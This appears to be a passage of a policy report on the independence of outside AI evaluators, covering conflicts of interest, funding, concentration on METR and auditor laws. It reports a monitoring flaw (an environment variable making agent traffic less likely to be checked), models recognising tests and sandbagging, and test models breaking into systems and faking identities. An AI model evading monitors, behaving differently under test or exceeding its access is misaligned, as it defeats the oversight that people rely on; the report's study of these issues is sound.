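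Finally, an evaluator that takes no money may still need to be invited back. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but worry about future invitations affected some of its drafting. METR has also been more candid than most organisations in disclosing that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

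*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of these arrangements as well as of the evaluator. It considers who controls the computing, funding and model access, how long access lasts, and whether the evaluator could continue the work alone. Kenya, for example, took part in a joint test of AI agents but had access only through that exercise, with no published terms for how long it would last or whether it would be renewed. METR has much more money and expertise, but its work at Anthropic also depends on access that the company can withdraw.

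METR has still published criticism of Anthropic. In May METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November it said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The May review is better evidence of independence, because a company gains nothing from hearing that its reasoning is poor. The November finding came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares, and some investors would have welcomed news that its models were improving twice as fast.

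### Bak-Coleman's criticism of the Forum's members

In the first of two essays, on 28 November, Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators, donors and AI companies form one connected group, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. His main example is Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight AI Standards. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University centre that received money from donors in the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence to direct philanthropy), and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the same movement. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

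Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure, not any individual's intentions. He asks how readers would feel about an environmental auditor whose money came from oil company investors through a charity. He also uses METR's own conflict-of-interest policy against it. Under the policy, staff are to imagine publishing the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would then have materially less trust in the assessment.

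Bloomfield's reply about crossed careers answers part of this, as does the fact that not all the connections suggest sympathy with the industry. Hedley signed the Forum's letter demanding stricter terms from OpenAI and its rivals, which someone friendly to the industry would have had little reason to do. Bak-Coleman also makes exceptions for some members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. His diagram shows who has worked with or paid whom, but not whether any of those ties changed a finding.

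His argument about public trust is stronger. A reader who doesn't know the people involved can judge only by the ties, and METR's policy accepts that this reader's view matters. But METR's own staff decide what the imagined outsider would think. An outside ethics panel could make that judgment with less risk of self-serving bias.

### The gaps in AEF-1

The Forum's AEF-1 standard and its published checklist are meant to make such ties visible. The reference list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's authors, so the evaluators largely wrote the rules on their own conflicts of interest. American accountants did the same for decades, until Congress created a regulator for them in 2002.

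In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for loopholes in the standard. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, and nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI. He thinks it leaves out decades of work on conflicts of interest in medicine, where the main journal editors' policy fits on about a page. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, evaluates the company, and then takes a well-paid job there. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

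AEF-1 does have a general condition that evaluators clearly disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and an honest evaluator in his example would have to mention the shares and the job. The specific questions still matter because people are bad at noticing their own conflicts, and a precise question makes it harder for them to dismiss a tie as irrelevant.

Employment is the clearest gap. AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. That leaves out someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

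- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist truthfully recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and appears as a contributor on the system card for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

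Bak-Coleman's information about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. This fits the promise on METR's website to disclose any conflicts it has not mitigated. Leaving out Cunningham's recent job is harder to reconcile with METR's test, since many reasonable readers would want to know about it, although Cunningham was one of many people on a report about four companies. The Forum could close this gap by asking about the past four years and any discussions of future work.

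Disclosure may not be enough when an evaluator's staff member is negotiating a job with an AI developer. American heart associations let experts with relevant ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly let the staff member collect evidence while colleagues write the conclusions.

The second gap concerns competitors. AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking this condition. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that a competitor owned, but could still do the evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over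 Goodfire, and a minority investment usually gives an investor little control. But he reads the clause correctly, and a rival's influence could make an evaluator harsher or give the rival a view of confidential work. The Forum's letter already goes further than AEF-1 by saying that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Adding that sentence to AEF-1 would fix the clause.

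The specific questions about shares seem to cover spouses and dependants but not siblings or close friends. METR's disclosure of personal relationships again went further than a narrow reading would require. Anthropic's rules for formal reviews of its risk reports are stricter than the evaluators' own standard, because they exclude reviewers with family or romantic ties to anyone at the company. This reflects a little poorly on the Forum, which wants to police Anthropic. But a ban on close friendships would be unworkable in a field this small, and a short description of the tie is probably the most one can ask.

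Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot address how the prospect of future access may influence current evaluations. This is probably true of any checklist, because if it asked whether evaluators hoped to return, nearly all would have to answer yes, and readers would learn nothing. The remedy has to be in the contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends written, multi-year terms for access and renewal, so that an evaluator who publishes a harsh report in the first year still has access in the second.

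*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity bias and the risk of capture across repeated engagements. Rotation does less to counter an evaluator's wish to be invited back. If the company picks each replacement, frequent rotation also gives it more chances to find a lenient evaluator.

The last gap is that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz's holding became public through the press, not an evaluator's checklist. METR's policy, as Protos quotes it, is that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", an aim that gives readers nothing to check. Evaluators can't easily find out what every donor owns, but they could ask their largest donors, say those who give more than 5% of the budget, and publish the answers or refusals.

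Bak-Coleman is mostly right about the wording, which would be easy to fix. He also calls the evaluations clearly captured, but his cases don't establish that. They show ties that readers would want to know about, but he doesn't identify a finding that was softer than the evidence justified, and METR's May review is evidence against his claim. Still, readers usually can't detect a softened finding without seeing the private evidence, so the lack of a known example isn't very reassuring.

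### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody has measured how much such ties change what AI evaluators report. The best evidence on auditors in general comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India where many polluting plants must have a private firm audit their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

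The researchers moved 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, to the new system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. A second team remeasured a random sample of the same emissions to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

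The old system was close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust that come out of a chimney. Independent measurement put the figure at 59%. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit, which suggests that they knew what result the plant needed.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another). That average is modest, but the cuts came mainly from the plants that polluted most.

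Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at plants under the new rules, so dishonest people were not the main cause of the misreporting. This supports Bak-Coleman's point that structure matters more than individual character, and weakens any defence of AI evaluators that relies on their good intentions.

The experiment can't be used to separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors might have been lazy if they were randomly assigned but never rechecked, and rechecks might not have stopped them from wanting to please the plant without central payment.

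### What carries over to AI

METR and Transluce already take no fees, which removes the payment part of Gujarat's problem. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and a plant in Gujarat that chose its own auditor could reward leniency even before paying anything. An unpaid evaluator that values its access probably responds to the same incentive, though less strongly. The Indian auditors also had a more direct temptation, because they could keep a client by reporting a false number. An AI evaluator that did this would risk its reputation among colleagues who read its reports closely, and none is known to have done so.

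Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job. Any qualified firm can measure chimney dust, but Goodfire can't easily replace SecureBio, and in some subjects there may be only one strong candidate. A neutral body could still choose among two or three qualified evaluators, or choose which of a company's models and training runs the evaluators examine. The company could object to a choice on stated grounds, such as a security problem, but not merely because it prefers someone else.

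Rechecking transfers best to AI evaluation. Emissions are easier to measure than misalignment, but much of an AI evaluator's work is grading transcripts, and a second team can regrade some of them. If an evaluator has graded 10% of a large set wrongly, a second team that regrades 20 transcripts at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). METR and Apollo are both looking for misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, though in different material, so each could regrade a sample of the other's transcripts if OpenAI allowed it. Regrading would not catch problems that neither team had looked for.

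The plants' response applies least to AI companies. The plants cut pollution because a regulator read the audits and could punish the worst offenders. An honest report on an AI company goes to the company and the public, and the company decides whether to act on it.

### Who should pay

Existing funding models differ in who pays the evaluator and who chooses it, and reformers sometimes address only one of these.

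| Model | Who chooses the evaluator | What it does well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company | The company | Pays for large teams quickly | A harsh evaluator may lose the client |
| Philanthropy | The company still decides whom to admit | Leaves the evaluator with no fee to lose | Donors may own shares in AI companies, or lose interest |
| Pooled levy on all frontier companies | Whoever runs the pool | Stops a single company cutting off payment | The companies may run the pool together |
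| Government | A public agency | Can come with legal powers and access to state secrets | Politicians can cut the budget or suppress results |

An advantage of company fees is that they grow with the work, which is why a consultancy like Accenture can offer more people than a nonprofit. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. The nonprofits would then not take Anthropic's money, but the evaluators with the fewest conflicts of interest would have to raise their own budgets while the consultancy, whose conflict is the most obvious, is paid.

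The field has relied on philanthropy so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this funding unpredictable and too small to support assessments on the scale needed. METR's $71 million shows that donors will give generously to a well-known organisation, but not that they will pay a second team to repeat its work. Such repeat work is much less exciting to fund, though the Gujarat evidence suggests it might be more useful.

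The same article proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. With a common fund, no evaluator would depend on one company's goodwill, but an association of the companies would have a shared interest in lenient evaluators. In Gujarat, neither individual plants nor an association of them controlled the pool. The companies could instead pay into a fund run by people with no stake in the companies, who would ideally choose the evaluators as well as pay them.

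Cost is a minor obstacle. If the deepest audits cost $5 million a year per company, in line with rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, auditing six companies would take $30 million a year. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. But if the pool is voluntary, a company that dislikes its report can stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would require a law.

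Government funding frees evaluators from depending on the company's goodwill more completely than the other sources of money do. But it makes them dependent on politicians, and the American centre's small budget and loss of leaders show the risk. Governments can also fund evaluators that they don't run, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that academics and civil society groups can evaluate models too. If several governments and foundations funded an evaluator, it would be hard for any one of them to pressure it. Someone other than the company would still need to decide that the evaluator gets access to the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would change the balance.

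## Objections to relying on one evaluator, and the replies

Even with better funding rules, relying heavily on one evaluator would still be a weakness. In 2026 a large part of the outside scrutiny of frontier AI came from METR, so if METR makes a mistake or loses an agreement, that affects what the public knows about several companies at once.

### How much depends on METR

The table compares METR's work in 2026, mostly from METR's own list of publications, with what other organisations were doing.

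| METR's work in 2026 | Others doing similar work |
|---|---|
| Working inside Anthropic with employee-like access | None so far |
| Assessing misaligned behaviour at OpenAI | Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, mostly on other questions |
| Assessing the internal models of four companies in one report | None |
| Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
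| Attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents | Redwood Research, at OpenAI only |
| Investigating the Hugging Face break-in | Redwood Research, in the same team |
| Testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release | Government institutes and several private evaluators |

METR also produces the time-horizon estimates, perhaps the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. In September its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face break-in and similar risks across the industry. A senator who reads that testimony, a review of Anthropic's risk report and a newspaper article about time horizons may think three independent sources agree, when all three rely on METR.

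This concentration is greatest in evaluations of misalignment and of the speed of AI research. SecureBio and the government institutes do most of the work on biology. Both companies say they want more evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic is talking to others, including Hugging Face. According to ITPro, OpenAI intends to keep working with several outside organisations with different expertise and approaches.

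### Which side needs the other more

A commenter on METR's online summary of its four-company report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator". A good deal of evidence supports this. METR conceded that its working relationships affected the report. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If Anthropic ended its agreement, METR would lose its best source of evidence, while Anthropic would lose some credibility but could look for another evaluator.

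But METR's position as the only well-known evaluator with this kind of access also gives it some bargaining power. A company with twenty respected evaluators to choose from could quietly replace a harsh one. If Anthropic dropped METR, journalists would notice, and no other private organisation could take over the work at the same level. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. In May METR publicly rejected the company's argument about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access and gave up any veto over its reports. This suggests that one harsh review doesn't end the relationship, but it doesn't prove that criticism is safe, because other things also changed in those months, particularly the summer's incidents.

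OpenAI is a less encouraging case, because METR accepted a much narrower assessment there than it had proposed. OpenAI had three other assessors in November, so it could have gone ahead without METR and still told the public that outsiders were looking at its models. An evaluator's bargaining power therefore seems to depend mostly on how embarrassing it would be for a company to have no credible evaluator.

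METR works with several companies, so losing one would harm it less than it would harm an evaluator with a single host. The four-company report is more vulnerable, because any of the four could have withdrawn and readers would have learned less about the industry from a report on three. This gives each company some influence over a project that mainly concerns the others.

### Six people in a large company

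After Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

METR's calendar shows the strain on it more clearly than its staff numbers do. Two of its staff began investigating the Hugging Face break-in while a colleague was still testing OpenAI's monitoring, and the study of research speed at Anthropic began the day after that test ended. Between September and early November, METR also took on Anthropic's own incidents, published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, placed its team at Anthropic and reviewed two chapters of the August risk report. So small an organisation probably couldn't do all of this without some of the work being late or superficial.

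*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* predicts that evaluators will move staff from research and pre-release testing to embedded work. Growing demand should eventually bring in more evaluators. In the short run, though, each new embedded team may mean less testing elsewhere, possibly at companies that have not let in any embedded evaluators.

A small team can still find important faults. The same paper describes one of the flaws that one METR researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring in March. Changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read as they run) caused Anthropic's system to misclassify the traffic from internal agents, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

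One skilled person with the right access can find something that a much larger staff has missed. But that person can't rule out flaws in the systems they had no time to examine, and a company as large as Anthropic has many such systems. Better tools help somewhat, but more evaluators would help more, if they don't all examine the same systems.

### Shared blind spots

How much a second or third evaluator adds depends on why evaluators miss problems. The numbers in the calculation below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

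Suppose each evaluator has a probability *q* of missing a particular serious problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* evaluators all miss it is *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.3 and three evaluators, that is 0.3³ = 0.027, or about 3%.

Now suppose that a share *b* of each evaluator's misses comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as a log the company has lost. This cause occurs with probability *bq*, and every evaluator then misses the problem. Otherwise, each evaluator misses it independently with a smaller probability *r*. Each evaluator's total chance of a miss is still *q*, so *bq* + (1 − *bq*)*r* = *q*, which gives *r* = (1 − *b*)*q* / (1 − *bq*). The chance that all *n* evaluators miss the problem is *bq* + (1 − *bq*)*r*ⁿ.

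For *q* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *n* = 3, the common cause contributes 0.15, *r* is about 0.176, and the total is about 0.155. The table repeats this calculation for other values, always with *q* = 0.3.

| Evaluators | No shared causes (*b* = 0) | A fifth shared (*b* = 0.2) | Half shared (*b* = 0.5) | Four fifths shared (*b* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
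| 3 | 3% | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6% | 15% | 24% |

If each evaluator misses 30% of problems and half of those misses have a common cause, a second evaluator is worth having but a fourth is nearly useless, because the chance that all of them miss a problem can't fall below 15%. Three evaluators would gain more from reducing the shared part from a half to a fifth than from adding any number of evaluators with the same weakness. A single evaluator whose miss rate fell from 30% to 15%, perhaps because the company gave it better access, would do about as well as three that share half their misses. The model ignores false alarms and assumes that a problem gets noticed if one evaluator finds it, which is optimistic if the others have published reassuring reports.

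Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, looks like a source of error that different evaluators share. Most evaluators study misalignment by putting a model in an artificial situation and watching what it does. A model that recognises one such situation as a test will probably recognise others, so a second evaluator who builds a similar situation may repeat the first one's mistake.

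The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the problem in its pre-release testing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

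A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving better because of it, so the 96% is not the share of results that were wrong. But an evaluator can't easily tell which results were wrong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said it suspected a test so often that the results seemed unreliable. UK AISI did publish results for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed how they behaved.

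The companies' own testers have the same problem. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The report also discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An outside team that repeats the company's type of test therefore adds less than its independence suggests.

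Evaluators can make the tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and studied whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use. But a more capable model will probably be better at spotting the remaining differences. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply, and suspected that other behaviours remained undetected.

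For a company that already has METR running behavioural tests, adding an interpretability team or a team that reads usage records would probably reduce the shared part of the risk more than adding another team that runs behavioural tests. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't write it down. With that access they can use steering, which changes a model's internal state while it works and can make it act less as though it were in a test. Evaluators can also study logs of ordinary work, which isn't staged, although a model may know that the company keeps logs.

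Evaluators may share other blind spots. They often receive the same files from the company. Many share donors, which could incline them towards similar views of what is dangerous. They also increasingly use AI to read the evidence, and if three organisations use the same model for this, their readings are not fully independent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme version of this, in which Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models. The review took 24 minutes. The model began by stating its conflict of interest, then found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. They were useful, and a human reviewer might have missed some of them. But if Claude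 models have a fault that they can't recognise in themselves, a Claude model is the reviewer least likely to find it.

### A leak or a scandal at one evaluator

METR (2026) describes two security incidents at METR that year, which show what can go wrong at an organisation that holds several companies' secrets.

In March, a METR researcher without access to anything sensitive was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which was open to the internet behind a Google login. The researcher had relied on AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its access key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of public-model credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce odd errors, and because it had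 no bill to watch.

In early May, METR got a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public services and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly put some outputs from restricted models in it. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

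No sensitive information seems to have leaked, but METR was lucky that the person who found the bug was friendly. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and started reviewing any app that researchers want to make public. It also volunteered a fairly embarrassing account of its mistakes, though it first showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes.

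The May incident also interrupted METR's work. While METR investigated, it switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. It was close to finishing its report on four companies at the time. Because METR evaluates several companies, a shutdown like this can delay work on most of the industry at once.

Using more evaluators wouldn't necessarily make secrets safer. If, for illustration, each evaluator had a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, three of them would have about a 14% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³). Each leak would probably expose less, because the secrets would be split among the evaluators. A company worried about its own secrets would prefer one well-protected evaluator, ideally one that doesn't also work for its rivals.

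Lawsuits can also expose secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a US federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's private report on a data breach. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents involving a loss of control, and lawyers in a case like that might want an evaluator's records. An evaluator that works for several companies would hold a lot of material that lawyers could request.

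A mistake at one evaluator can also cause harm at several companies. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, mistakenly gave Anthropic and OpenAI models internet access. Anthropic's models then broke into three organisations' systems, and an OpenAI model found and used login details to operate a real website. UK AISI gave models internet access deliberately, and one of its test agents invented fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project.

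These failures did not discredit outside evaluation. The next month, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more access. People seem willing to forgive carelessness, at least when the evaluator admits it and the models' behaviour is the bigger story. They might be much less forgiving if an evaluator knowingly softened a finding, because readers of heavily redacted reports rely almost entirely on the evaluator's honesty.

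Financial auditing has been through a scandal of that seriousness. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. The profession survived under a new regulator, largely because the other four firms could take over Andersen's clients. If METR collapsed, Anthropic would have no comparable organisation to turn to, and confidentiality agreements would make it hard to reuse much of what METR's staff had learned about the companies.

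After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained, and governments had reason to worry about losing another. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the fear of being left with three firms had influenced them. People who want outside scrutiny of AI companies have a similar reason to go easy on METR. They would do better to treat its mistakes as they would any other evaluator's, which is easier when there are other evaluators to turn to.

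### One organisation's view of risk

METR began by asking whether AI agents could act on their own, and this still shapes what it measures. Its four-company report organizes the evidence by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and METR describes the exercise as a step towards an approach others could repeat. If companies expect METR's questions, they will prepare for those and may pay less attention to other risks, such as theft of model weights or harm to users' mental health.

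METR's judgments also affect numbers that people quote without knowing how METR reached them. Its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, roughly halved when METR stopped counting successes gained through shortcuts. Excluding those successes makes sense for measuring useful skill, but someone worried about agents that break rules to reach a goal might be more interested in the higher figure.

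Researchers don't yet agree enough on methods to justify treating any one approach as the standard. Anka Reuel told NPR that researchers still don't know how to evaluate even the simplest kinds of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. If everybody adopted METR's methods now, they might also adopt its mistakes and find them harder to correct later.

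METR can fairly reply that it publishes its reasoning for others to criticize and that nobody has to accept its definitions. A common measure is also useful even when imperfect. Time horizons let people compare models from different companies over several years, which they couldn't do if each company chose its own test. OpenAI, not METR, decided that all four of its November assessments would concern alignment and safeguards.

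The objection is therefore mostly about who else is heard. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to include different viewpoints as well as different expertise. An embedded team from Hugging Face might offer a different viewpoint, since the company runs a platform for openly shared models and has suffered an AI break-in.

### The case for a few evaluators

One good argument for concentration is that few people know how to test a frontier model for deception, understand a company's training systems, and can be trusted with its secrets. Suppose there are enough of them for one strong team, which misses a serious problem 30% of the time. If they split into three weaker teams, each might miss it 50% of the time. If all three teams shared half of those misses, they would all miss the problem about 28% of the time, which is barely better than the single team. If each missed it 60%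 of the time, again with half of the misses shared, all three would miss it about 36% of the time, which is worse. Until there are more qualified people, it may be better to have one or two strong teams.

An evaluator also gets better at examining a company the longer it stays. A newcomer would struggle to find a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring. Ten evaluators at one company would also take a lot of its safety staff's attention away from other work. Standard contracts would save some legal work, but engineers would still have to explain the same systems ten times.

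A single evaluator can compare companies in a way that several evaluators with different methods can't. The public has so far seen little of this benefit, because METR tried not to invite comparisons in its four-company report. If METR ranked the companies' safeguards in its next report, this argument for a single evaluator would be much stronger.

Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor more easily when there are many. When one evaluator is widely respected, a company that chooses an unknown one invites questions. This protection is modest. Anthropic had worked with METR for years, but the first embedded partner it announced was Accenture, with which it already did business.

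### Several evaluators, rotation or outside assignment

The most popular remedy is to use several evaluators, and OpenAI has four. But Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire mostly answer different questions, so each question usually has only one evaluator, and a problem that evaluator misses will probably stay hidden. Four specialists cover more than one generalist, which helps with capacity, but they reduce blind spots only where two of them examine the same thing.

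France has long required companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint at least two auditors from separate firms, who divide the work, check each other's share and sign one opinion. A company that falls out with one auditor still has to satisfy the other, and a smaller firm can gain experience by working with a larger one. Academic studies have found limited evidence that joint audits improve the quality of accounts, and some evidence that they cost more. Dividing the work may limit the benefit, since one firm sees much of the evidence first and the other mainly reviews what it did. Denmark dropped a similar requirement in 2005.

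A joint opinion also hides disagreements from readers. Separate conclusions would be better for AI, because the evidence is often ambiguous and the reasons for a disagreement may be the most informative part of a report. The forum's letter proposes that companies allow and encourage evaluators to explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. With separate conclusions, a company could quote the milder one and ignore the other, as it can already quote only the good news from a single report that contains both good and bad.

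Rotation mainly addresses the risk that evaluators become too familiar with the company. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow up to 20 after a public tender or 24 for a joint audit. The United States lets the firm stay but requires a new lead partner after five years. These periods are too long for an industry that changes so much within a year. Rotating much more often would waste the detailed knowledge that makes embedded evaluators useful, and with so few organisations to choose from, companies would soon return to the same ones. Changing some members of the team every year or so would be more practical. The newcomers could start by re-examining one of their predecessors' conclusions, which would give the company something like a delayed second evaluation.

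*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests cooling-off periods, mainly to keep secrets from reaching a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible employer. It would also make the job less attractive, and the field already struggles to match what AI companies pay.

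Outside assignment, in which a neutral body chooses the evaluator, is the only one of these remedies that stops a company from picking a friendly evaluator. It would also make evaluators less afraid of not being invited back, but it would not address evaluation awareness or any other blind spot that all the candidates share.

While qualified evaluators are scarce, a second team is probably most valuable on a few important claims where it can examine the same evidence by a different method. OpenAI could try this without recruiting anyone by having METR and Goodfire examine the same checkpoints and publish separate conclusions. Readers would then learn whether behavioural tests and a study of the model's internals found the same problems. OpenAI would have to change Goodfire's terms, which now give priority to OpenAI's own researchers.

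## Laws and licensing schemes for AI auditors

Evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 because the companies agreed to it. A law could require every frontier company to accept an audit, including those that haven't invited evaluators. It could give auditors a right of access, so that OpenAI, for example, couldn't limit Apollo to a list of approved employees. It could require auditors to hold a licence, which a company's business partner might not get. It could forbid retaliation against evaluators who publish unfavorable findings or employees who talk to evaluators. It could also penalize a bad result with, for example, a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

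As of December 2026, most laws and proposals include only one or two of these powers. In the table, SB and AB mark bills that began in California's Senate and Assembly, and a dash marks a missing answer.

| Instrument | Duty to be audited | Right of access | Licence for auditors | Protection from retaliation | Consequence for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Promise only | None | None | None | None |
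| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, in two forms | Yes, including staff and unredacted records | Yes, for audits of the largest companies | None for staff; verifiers immune from some lawsuits | Fines; emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | — | — | None | — | Government must convince a court |
| California SB 53 | None | None | None | For some employees | Fines for breaking transparency rules |
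| California SB 813 | None | None | Optional | None | Auditor can lose its status |
| California AB 1405 | None | None | Compulsory registration from 2029 | For auditors' own staff | Auditor can lose its registration |
| Connecticut SB 5 | None; a pilot programme | — | — | For whistleblowers on frontier models | — |
| Virginia's 2026 act | None; a study | None | Under study | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Yes | None | For some outside testers | Fines under the EU's AI Act |

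### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* prints much of the text, which describes four layers of control: the company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is brought in, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

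Under the Accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", which is broader than testing a model. But Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies get to "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

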